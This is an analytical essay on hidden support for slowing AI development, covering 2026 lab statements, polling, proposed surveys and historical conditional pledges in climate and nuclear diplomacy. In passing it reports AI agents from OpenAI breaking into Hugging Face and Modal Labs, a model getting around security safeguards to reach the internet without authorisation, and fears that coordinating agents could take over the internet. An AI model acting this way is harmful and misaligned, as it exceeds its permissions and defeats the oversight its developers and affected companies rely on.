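Campaigners and think tanks also hide their views. In 2026, the director of a French think tank on AI safety described a joint submission that around ten civil society organisations had drafted for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a global call for red lines on AI, and privately they took catastrophic risks seriously. But the submission referred several times to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks.

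The drafters wanted the letter to gain them access to senior officials. They feared that if it named a risk the officials doubted, the officials would dismiss the whole letter without reading the rest. The director's think tank spent two weeks deciding what to do and pushed for the letter to name the risks. It then declined to sign and sent a separate submission that named them. He admits that his organisation did something similar when it removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

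This is unusually direct evidence of a gap between private and public views, because the director knew the people involved. The organisations were hiding their worries from officials, but they talked about these risks freely among themselves, so a count of how many were worried would have taught them nothing. A conditional pledge might still have helped if each had promised to name the risk provided that the other nine did, because officials would find it harder to dismiss ten respectable organisations than one. Even that wouldn't have worked if officials were going to throw away the letter regardless of who signed it.

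The director sees the same self-censorship on a larger scale in a United Nations consultation on AI, which received 1,534 submissions. About 7% raised the loss of control over AI, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or human disempowerment, although more than 200 called for red lines. These numbers are much weaker evidence than the joint letter, because organisations that didn't mention extinction may not fear it.

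### Officials who have never had the conversation

The same director thinks officials themselves are hiding very little. In his view, a large majority of the people who organise AI summits, work at the OECD or staff the European Commission have never had a conversation about the catastrophic risks of AI, though he accepts that some have considered the danger and rejected it. If he is right, most of them have no private view on AI restraint for a pledge to reveal.

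He blames this partly on who gets to meet them. In 2023, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Colleagues sometimes told him that an institution was "already covered", but he then found that one person had given one talk there years before. Even a striking event may not start the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model drew governments' attention to AI-assisted hacking in 2026, but he found that ministers' advisers would talk only about cyberattacks or ask whether the whole thing was hype.

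Other campaigners say much the same. An American advocacy group that regularly met the congressional staff responsible for AI policy was startled by how many had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks to public safety. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says that most decision-makers are still uninformed. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices.

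All these people make a living from such conversations, and the director warns readers about his own interest. An older survey gives some independent support. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The share who thought governments should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Officials who already privately favoured regulation could have said so in the first survey, so much of the increase probably came from people who formed or changed an opinion. Across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials don't negotiate with AI companies or foreign governments, but it would be surprising if their national counterparts had all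 made up their minds much earlier.

A third possibility is that officials have heard the argument and dislike it. The policy writer Dean Ball left the 2026 AI summit in Delhi with the impression that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, partly because they see AGI as an American imperialist idea. The director replies that this is a reason to send advocates who don't work for American companies. But if the subject is impolite, a visitor would have trouble telling whether an official who says nothing about it is ignorant, unconvinced or privately alarmed.

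The evidence that senior officials haven't discussed the subject seems stronger than the evidence that they privately support restraint. Soares can point to a few private remarks, whereas several groups have met hundreds of politicians and staff and keep reporting that the subject is new to them. This affects what campaigners should do first, because if they asked for pledges now, many officials would decline simply because they had never thought about the question, and the low count would look like opposition. The director recommends repeated conversations, ideally with several independent people, because he expects a single meeting to achieve almost nothing. ControlAI's results suggest that he may be too pessimistic about single meetings, at least if the goal is a signature.

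Briefings can also create hidden support. Conditional pledges are meant for people such as an official who is convinced by a briefing but sees that his colleagues are silent. The director suggests anonymous joint statements through which civil servants, policymakers and lab employees could say what they already think, so he evidently believes that some of them hold views they haven't voiced.

### A public majority that nobody is hiding

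Support for stronger AI rules is widespread and easy to find among the American public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of those surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 68% and 8% for a second survey in June and July, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the later survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little".

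People who want more regulation may want it to protect children or personal data, so these answers don't show how many want to slow AI down. Other pollsters have asked directly about a pause. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause but not that any had opposed it, which may have raised support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

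None of this support is hidden, because people express it to pollsters and newspapers print the results. Politicians would therefore learn nothing new from a pledge showing that a majority of the public supports AI restraint. They may also have a sound reason for not acting on that support. In 2025, only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, so a politician who ignored the majority had little reason to fear losing votes.

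People can underestimate even an open majority, as Americans do with support for climate policy. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway. They may think they are in a minority, or that companies will do as they like whatever the public wants. The people who build AI may misjudge the public most. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts, and Pew's Eileen Yam told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that insiders were surprised by how far apart the two groups were.

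### The survey that nobody has run

No published survey appears to have asked people both whether they favour AI restraint and how many of their peers they think agree. The survey of NLP researchers came closest, but its questions were about regulation and research priorities, and it is more than four years old. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts no clear majority but says the answers might reveal unexpected common ground. Also asking the experts in each country what they expect those in the other to say would show whether they already know about any common ground.

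In a useful survey of lab employees, an outside organisation would question a random sample at each company and never give the employer individual answers. About 400 responses per lab would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Employees would say whether they would support slowing down if the other leading labs did the same, and separately whether they would support a six-month pause on the same condition. They would then estimate how many out of 100 colleagues, and how many out of 100 people at rival labs, would say yes. Climate researchers already use paired questions of this kind, and Powdthavee and Geiger relied on such data. A reward for accurate guesses would discourage people from simply writing 50.

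The survey should also ask whether respondents have told a colleague or manager their view, and how many others would have to speak publicly before they would. If 70% of a lab's staff supported a conditional pause, but staff guessed on average that 35% did and few supporters had told anyone, that would be strong evidence of hidden support.

Interviewers should first ask officials whether they have ever discussed slowing AI development with anyone. They could then ask for the officials' views, give a random half a short, balanced briefing, and ask everyone again a few weeks later. Officials who had been hiding a settled opinion should give much the same answer both times and be more supportive in a secret ballot than on a signed form. If the French director is right, many would begin with no opinion, and the briefing would change their answers far more than secrecy would.

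Researchers could test whether revealing support changes anything by telling half of the participants the true level of support, then offering everyone a real conditional pledge to sign. The Riyadh experiment had a similar design. A survey could not do the same for the heads of the leading labs, because there are so few of them that even an anonymous total might reveal who said what. They would need a way to submit in secret what each would agree to and on what conditions.

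## The public statements of 2026

No such survey has appeared, but during 2026 the labs' leaders and employees said a good deal in public about what they wanted. Their statements were rough experiments, because people learned from each one where others stood and could see in the following weeks whether anyone behaved differently. The first statement concerned military uses of AI, not the speed of development, but its organisers openly relied on the power of revealed support.

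### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI for the same permission, and xAI had already given it. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to refuse as well. They accused the Pentagon of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wanted "to create shared understanding and solidarity", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

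By late afternoon on Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the statement, some anonymously. That was about one in 1,200 employees of Google's parent company and at least one in 250 at OpenAI. The statement wasn't a conditional pledge, because nobody who signed it promised to do anything if others did.

The most useful information came that evening from Sam Altman, who wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the dispute was now "an issue for the whole industry" (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*). So by Friday morning, anyone following the news knew where Anthropic and OpenAI stood. If the Pentagon's strategy depended on people not knowing this, it should have failed.

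But Altman had also told his staff that he still hoped for a deal. Late on Friday, hours after the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", he announced one. He said the agreement contained the two limits Anthropic had wanted, although OpenAI had agreed to allow use for "any lawful purpose". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, found it unclear how the contract could do both, and suggested it might simply restate existing law and military policy. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

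If Altman's account is right, OpenAI kept to its red lines and disagreed with Anthropic only about how to write them down. Amodei's account implies that OpenAI gave in a day after learning how many people wanted it to hold firm. The government had given it a strong reason to give in. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract by refusing and risked losing every customer that also worked for the military, while its replacement stood to gain the Pentagon's business. On either account, the employees didn't get the joint negotiation they had hoped for.

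The employees' solidarity lasted longer, and they showed it in ways that didn't require their leaders' permission. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that nearly 900 people eventually signed. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal.

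They had less success with Google's leaders, who signed their own classified deal on 27 April while researchers were protesting, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). In 2018, a staff revolt had persuaded Google not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage (Fortune, 2026). This time, the leaders went ahead knowing that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal.

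### From Davos to Anthropic's June report

The year's earliest conditional remarks came from the heads of AI companies. In January, Amodei and Hassabis held a public conversation at Davos about what happens once AI is smarter than people, and the World Economic Forum published the transcript. Amodei said he would "figure something out" with Hassabis if they were the only two in the race. The public learned from this that he was willing in principle, and because he said it in front of Hassabis, each man also knew that the other knew.

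But both men also knew that the condition was false. A statement about a race between two labs leaves open what the speaker would do in a race among five or six. Hassabis's openness to an internationally coordinated pause likewise left open what he would do without such coordination. Neither man proposed a date or listed the labs that would have to join, so the other had nothing specific to respond to.

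An internal test result could have triggered Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause, which the San Francisco marchers say the company dropped in February. The conditional expectation in its June post, *When AI builds itself*, instead depends on several companies in several countries acting.

A sceptic would say that Anthropic replaced a promise it might soon have to keep with one it would probably never have to keep. A more charitable explanation is that the company had concluded that stopping alone wasn't viable, and said so honestly. It is hard to tell which is right, because a lab that wanted joint restraint and a lab that just wanted credit for saying it did could both have written the June post.

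The post did give rivals new information, as Axios considered Anthropic the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company explained its reasons in unusual detail, reporting that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 because AI was doing more of the work. No other lab accepted the offer that summer. Anthropic also kept building, and its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks because of the government's export controls, not a voluntary pause.

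### What the July signatures added

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. A week later, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down or promise to do so themselves. They wanted "the option to buy time", wording similar to that of Anthropic's June post, in which the company wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" (quoted in Blogshop's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*).

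The number of signatures is weaker evidence of hidden support than it appears, because about three-quarters came from two companies whose leaders supported the statement. Of the 1,134 people on the list on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders had signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees of these two companies therefore needed little courage to sign, and some may have expected signing to please their managers.

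Nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 in all, kept their names off the list. Some may dislike publicity. The list gives an employer even for anonymous signers, so a researcher could check whether the anonymous share was higher at Google and Meta than at Anthropic. If it was, fear of the employer would be a likely reason for staying anonymous.

Notebookcheck reported 1,293 signatures by the morning of 30 July, and the final total was 1,386. More than 80% of the final signers were on the list by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers had gathered most of the signatures before publishing. If hundreds of cautious employees had been waiting for colleagues to go first, a larger second wave should have followed once the names were public. About 250 people did join later, and some of them may have been waiting for colleagues to sign first.

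The leaders already knew a good deal about one another's views. On 16 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were converging on regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems. The July statement extended this agreement from testing to the pace of AI development, and showed that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta shared it.

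According to the same Axios article, Trump administration officials publicly championed deregulation but admitted in private that leaving AI entirely alone was untenable. This is one of the year's clearer signs of a gap between public and private views. Altman said at the end of July that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. So at least some support for restraint reached the government in private conversations that other governments, and perhaps other labs, couldn't hear.

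In his comment about common knowledge, John Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. If common knowledge was all that had been missing, some joint design work should have followed the statement. But when Amodei published his plan for pacing the frontier more than six weeks later, he still listed coordination between companies as a future step that would need the government's help.

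### Nine hours on 12 September

The heads of the four biggest labs took the same side on a single Saturday. Berkowitz gives the times.

| Time (Eastern) | Who | What he said | His earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slower pace | Signed the July statement |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown |
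| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier | Had talked about pacing since July |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Open to a pause if countries could coordinate |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. In Parekh's summary, Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

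Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. The steps that would slow anyone down depended on other companies and on governments. Musk, Altman and Hassabis replied in vaguer terms, and none of the sentences Berkowitz quotes from them contains a date, a limit or a promise.

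### Why they agreed so quickly

The day looks like a cascade of hidden support. Musk is the best example because he had avoided the earlier calls, then changed his public position within about an hour. Altman and Hassabis both said they agreed with Amodei, which is easier than being the first to propose that one's own company slow down.

Most of what the leaders said hadn't been hidden, though. Altman had already told reporters that slowing down was "in everyone's interest". On Friday, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, he also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. So he had at least partly made up his mind before Amodei published. If the leaders had shown one another drafts during the week, the nine hours would reflect their publicity plans and be very weak evidence of who was waiting for whom.

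Amodei's own account also counts against hidden support, because he describes himself as newly convinced and doesn't claim to have kept quiet about an earlier belief. He wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically from about the summer of 2026, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal together. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable group with similar faults might take over the entire internet.

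The break-in shocked every lab at once. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. If four people receive the same alarming news, all four may change their minds without any of them influencing the others. This explains why the leaders moved in the same direction over the summer, but not why they spoke on the same day, 53 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

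Political pressure fits the timing better. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". Six days later, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Members of Congress were urging the House speaker to stay in session to deal with AI, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems, and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

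That would make the agreement self-interested, though not necessarily insincere. David Sacks took a harsher view. He and Amodei had already argued in August about whether AI companies wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). When Sacks issued his dare on the night of 12 September, he wrote that a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

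His test can give good evidence that a lab sincerely wants a slower pace, but little evidence that it doesn't. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that 20% of sincere labs would slow down alone, and that 5% of insincere ones would do it for the publicity. A lab that accepts the dare then has an 80% chance of being sincere. A lab that declines still has a 46% chance, only slightly below the initial 50%, because most sincere labs would decline too.

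The most plausible account is that the break-in and the speed of AI research changed what at least some of the leaders wanted, political pressure made September a good time to say so, and Amodei's essay gave the others something to agree with. Hidden support may have played a part, especially for Musk. But most of the support that existed before the summer was already public, and much of the support expressed in September seems to have been new.

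### What the companies did next

Anthropic quickly kept its one unconditional promise. In October, it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This gives rivals an outsider's account of what the company is doing, which a signature can't provide. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, an unflattering result for a company that wanted to slow down.

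On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Amodei wrote that the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. In early December, Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They included Nvidia, whose chief executive had dissented in September, and Meta, whose chief executive had complained about his rivals' talk of doom. The White House deadline had brought in these two companies when Amodei's essay had not, although hiring auditors doesn't by itself slow any company down.

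On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing and announced what Anthropic would do alone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later the same day, so the two rivals had again agreed in public within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

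Anthropic's actions in September went further than its statements and at least partly answered Sacks. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

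It is harder to say how much Anthropic sacrificed. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one morning, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. If investors start to reward such announcements, even a lab that cares only about its share price will have a reason to make them.

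The 14-day wait before using a new model for research on improving future models is the most revealing of the steps, because Amodei also said what he wanted from everyone else. He proposed a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This is close to a conditional pledge with specific numbers, although he addressed it to Congress and not to the other labs. However, a company that wanted to burden its competitors might make the same proposal.

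The mathematician Häggström calculated that if six more generations of models remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, but now thought 85 km/h was more accurate than 50. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that Anthropic is on such a course. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

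Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead, which makes its rivals race too, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

As part of that strategy, Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He wrote that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. If he is right, a few honest remarks can change a rival's behaviour, though partly because the rival is losing staff. Mowshowitz pointed out that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice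 they don't much care about. That would be preference falsification in favour of safety, and it would lead rivals to overestimate how many researchers want the practice.

### Whether anything has slowed down

Most of the steps that companies took or announced after the summer would affect the pace of development only slightly, or not at all.

| Step | Company | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
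| Safety teams and auditors | Six companies | Nothing directly |
| Pause in general releases | Anthropic | Public access to new models |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of the newest model to improve later ones |
| Training delay in September | OpenAI | Its most powerful models |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic | Its next generation of models |

A pause in releases may not slow research much, because a company can still use unreleased models internally. The 14-day wait has a similar limit. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every 90 days, the wait would keep each one out of this research for about 16% of that time, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime.

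The two training delays are the best candidates for a real slowdown, but other changes could easily outweigh them. If AI doubled a lab's rate of progress, the lab would achieve in 26 weeks what used to take 52. Even if it stopped all research for six of those weeks, it would achieve what used to take 40. A delay in pretraining stops much less research than that, since staff can keep improving their methods while they wait.

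Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly double its earlier fastest pace. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited AI's work on improving AI for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. By the end of November, there was good evidence that at least two of the four labs had sped up while their leaders were calling for a slower pace.

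METR published its findings before Anthropic announced the delay, so they can't show whether the delay worked. To find out, METR or another evaluator would have to repeat the measurement in 2027. It would also help to know when each lab starts its largest training runs, how much computing power those runs use, and how much time passes between model generations. Without such figures, a lab could truthfully announce repeated delays while its models improved faster.

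None of the delays depended on a rival's promise. OpenAI postponed training after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei said that Anthropic acted on its own initiative and would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security in January. He didn't offer to extend it if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI delayed their next models too, although all three had publicly agreed with him in September.

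## Conditional offers between governments

For decades, governments have told one another that they would cut emissions further, or give up nuclear weapons, if others did the same. This is the kind of offer that Amodei left out. Many of these offers are now old enough to judge. Such offers matter for AI because the labs say a long slowdown must include China, and companies can't arrange that alone.

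### What a state can want in private

Kuran's idea of a private preference fits a single person. In a state, people disagree, and the result of a vote depends on what they are voting on. Suppose a cabinet of nine is deciding whether to offer to pause AI development if a rival country pauses too. Four ministers would go through with it. The other five wouldn't, but they support the offer because they expect the rival to refuse and think the offer will look good. The cabinet approves the offer 9–0. If the rival accepts, the cabinet votes 5–4 against pausing. If one of those five had been willing to pause, the vote on the offer would still have been 9–0, but the cabinet would have voted 5–4 to pause.

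A statement that a government "privately favours restraint" could mean that its leader likes the idea or that a majority is ready to act on it. Even that majority may be gone by the time the pledge's condition is met. A rival needs to know whether the people in office then will act, and a leader's private wishes are weak evidence of that.

Officials, unlike frightened employees, may also stay silent to protect their bargaining position. If other countries knew that a government would cut its emissions by 30% whatever they did, they would have no need to offer anything in return. A negotiator may know exactly how many others agree with him and still hide his government's willingness so that he can trade it for concessions. A conditional pledge could still help an official who is afraid of his own minister, or a small country that doesn't want to annoy a large one, but it does much less for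 a negotiator who is holding out for a better deal.

### The Copenhagen pledges

After the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, developed countries sent the United Nations their emissions targets for 2020. The UNFCCC's official list, *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*, has 16 entries, and 11 of them depend in some way on what other countries do. The table compares five of these with the same countries' targets four years later, as given in the *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) by the Climate Change Authority, the Australian government's official adviser.

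| Government | Cut promised without conditions | Cut offered if others did enough | Target in early 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% | 30% | 20%, with 30% still on offer |
| Norway | 30% | 40% | 30%, with 40% still on offer |
| Australia | 5% | 15% or 25% | 5%, with the rest still on offer |
| New Zealand | None | 10–20% | 5%, with 10–20% still on offer |
| Japan | None | 25% | 3.8% |

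The cuts are relative to 1990, except that Australia used 2000 and Japan's later target used 2005. None of the five had moved to its higher figure.

The EU's condition was that other developed countries commit to "comparable" cuts and that developing countries contribute adequately. Australia and New Zealand wanted other developed countries to make efforts comparable to *theirs*. The larger cuts that might have satisfied everybody were therefore waiting behind one another's conditions. The European Commission later looked at the move to 30% and did not propose it, because the conditions had not been met, according to EUbusiness. According to a press statement quoted in *Capacity4dev*'s

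 online library, an EU site for development workers, countries could have closed 2–3 billion tonnes of the gap in yearly emissions by dropping the conditions and making their largest promised cuts. The whole gap between the pledges and a path likely to keep warming below 2°C was 8–12 billion tonnes.

It is hard to tell from the 30% offer how much Europe wanted a 30% cut. European leaders first made the offer in 2007, when a global treaty still looked possible. They repeated it in January 2010, a few weeks after Copenhagen had failed to produce one, so they ran little risk of having to honour it soon. Ed Miliband, then Britain's climate secretary, told edie that keeping the offer open sent "a strong signal to the world". But Murray's *Chances of EU adopting 30 per cent emission target ebb away* reports that EU members were divided over the higher target and that Belgium had just proposed 25%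 as a compromise. The conditional offer let governments that wanted 30% and governments that wanted 20% agree to the same pledge, much as in the case of the cabinet of nine.

The European Greens complained that even a 30% cut would require little beyond the expected trend in emissions (Greens/EFA). They were partly right. The EU's emissions in 2020 were more than 30% below the 1990 level, although pandemic lockdowns contributed. The unconditional 20% pledge is better evidence of what Europe wanted, because the EU had made it law by the end of 2008, before it knew what others would do.

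### What happened when a condition was met

Australia set out its conditions in unusual detail. To cut its emissions by more than 5%, it wanted clear targets from other large emitters, some reason to believe them, and agreed accounting rules. To cut them by 15%, it also wanted developed countries to reduce their combined emissions by 15–25% from 1990 levels, and the world to be on track to stabilise greenhouse gases at 510–540 parts per million.

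In February 2014, the Climate Change Authority judged that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met and those for 25% had not. The conditions for 15% were borderline. Researchers put the developed countries' combined cut at 12–18%, which straddled the bottom of the required range, and most studies projected greenhouse gas concentrations of about 550 parts per million. Four industry groups replied that even the conditions for going beyond 5% had not been met, mainly because large developing countries hadn't promised substantial cuts. The Authority pointed out that this requirement applied only to the higher targets.

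The Authority recommended a cut of at least 15%, partly for other reasons, but the government kept the target at 5%, as RenewEconomy reported. Tony Abbott had become prime minister the previous September, after promising to repeal a tax on carbon emissions. He had already abolished one climate advisory body and introduced a bill to abolish the Authority too, according to AFP (2014). The Authority reviewed the evidence again in a later report and reached the same conclusion, but again failed to persuade the government.

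Abbott could stay at 5% without breaking his predecessors' word. Their policy said that the government would not go above 5% until certain things happened, but it didn't promise to go above 5% once they did. Their submission to the United Nations offered "up to 15%", which includes 5%. Similarly, if the United States promised not to pause AI development until China did, China could fully meet that condition and the United States would still have no obligation to pause.

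### Pakistan's offers to India

Pakistan has made much larger conditional offers, and India has never accepted one. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists several that followed India's first nuclear test in 1974: that both countries join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so give up any right to nuclear weapons, that they open all their nuclear sites to international safeguards, that they inspect each other's sites, and that they ban nuclear tests in the region. In *Adviser Sartaj Aziz's address at ISSI on Pakistan's Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Aziz (2016) still cited the treaty offer as proof of Pakistan's good intentions.

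Pakistan was building a bomb at the time, according to a paper published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, so the decision came before the Indian test. In 1978, American officials discovered that Pakistan was covertly buying equipment to enrich uranium. When they asked for assurances about another part of the programme, the foreign minister replied that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes". The next spring, the United States tried to arrange "mutual restraint" between India and Pakistan, but neither was interested.

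A sincere government might also have run a secret weapons programme while making these offers. A country in a stag hunt that expects its rival to build weapons will build them too, even if it would prefer that neither did. The programme shows what Pakistan expected India to do, but not what Pakistan would have done if India had accepted. India had strong reasons to refuse, because the treaty recognised China, its other rival, as a nuclear power, and India would have disarmed while China kept its weapons. Pakistan could be fairly sure of a refusal, so the offer would have suited it whether or not it was sincere.

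The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how two conditions can block each other. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including India and Pakistan, have ratified it. In September 2000, India promised not to block the treaty from taking effect, which the Arms Control Association took to mean that India would join once the other 43 had done so. The wording of India's position meant that Pakistan, one of the 43, would have to go first, but Pakistan demanded that India sign as well. Neither has signed, though both could truthfully say they were ready to join.

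In August 2016, Pakistan made a smaller proposal. It and India had each declared that they would conduct no more nuclear tests, and Pakistan offered to turn the two declarations into a joint agreement (Arms Control Association's *Pakistan and a Bilateral Non-Testing Agreement With India*). A Pakistani spokesman said in The Express Tribune that either country could drop its own declaration at will, but an agreement would be "difficult to withdraw unilaterally". He also said that it would send a positive signal to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that both wanted to join. A critic in South Asian Voices thought the real purpose was to send that signal and to embarrass India. Another contributor, Hina Pandey, called the idea a "non-starter". Six years later, Pakistan was still hoping for a positive response (Pakistan, 2022).

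Here too, the unconditional promises did more than the conditional one. Pakistan could say in 2022 that it had not tested since 1998, even with no agreement in place. The Stimson Center's *A Normal Nuclear Pakistan* recommends another unconditional step, signing the test ban without waiting for India. It argues that signing would not weaken Pakistan's ability to deter an attack, which makes this unilateral step much easier to recommend.

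Countries also tend to propose the kind of restraint that would limit their rival most. India offered an agreement that neither country would use nuclear weapons first, and Pakistan refused because it relies on those weapons to offset India's larger army. Pakistan objects to a treaty that would only stop new production of bomb material, because it would "freeze the existing asymmetries". Chinese officials could make the same objection to an American offer to hold AI at its present level while American labs are ahead. If they refused, it would show that they disliked those terms, but they might still accept others.

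### The High Ambition Coalition

A public alliance of governments seems to have worked better at the Paris climate talks in December 2015. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had spent some months gathering ministers from rich and poor countries in private. In the second week of the talks, they went public as the High Ambition Coalition. The EU and a group of 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries backed it, and the United States soon joined. They wanted regular reviews of every country's targets and a mention of 1.5°C as a limit on warming. Brazil, which usually negotiated alongside China and India, joined the day before the talks ended. The final agreement included the reviews and an aim to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5°C.

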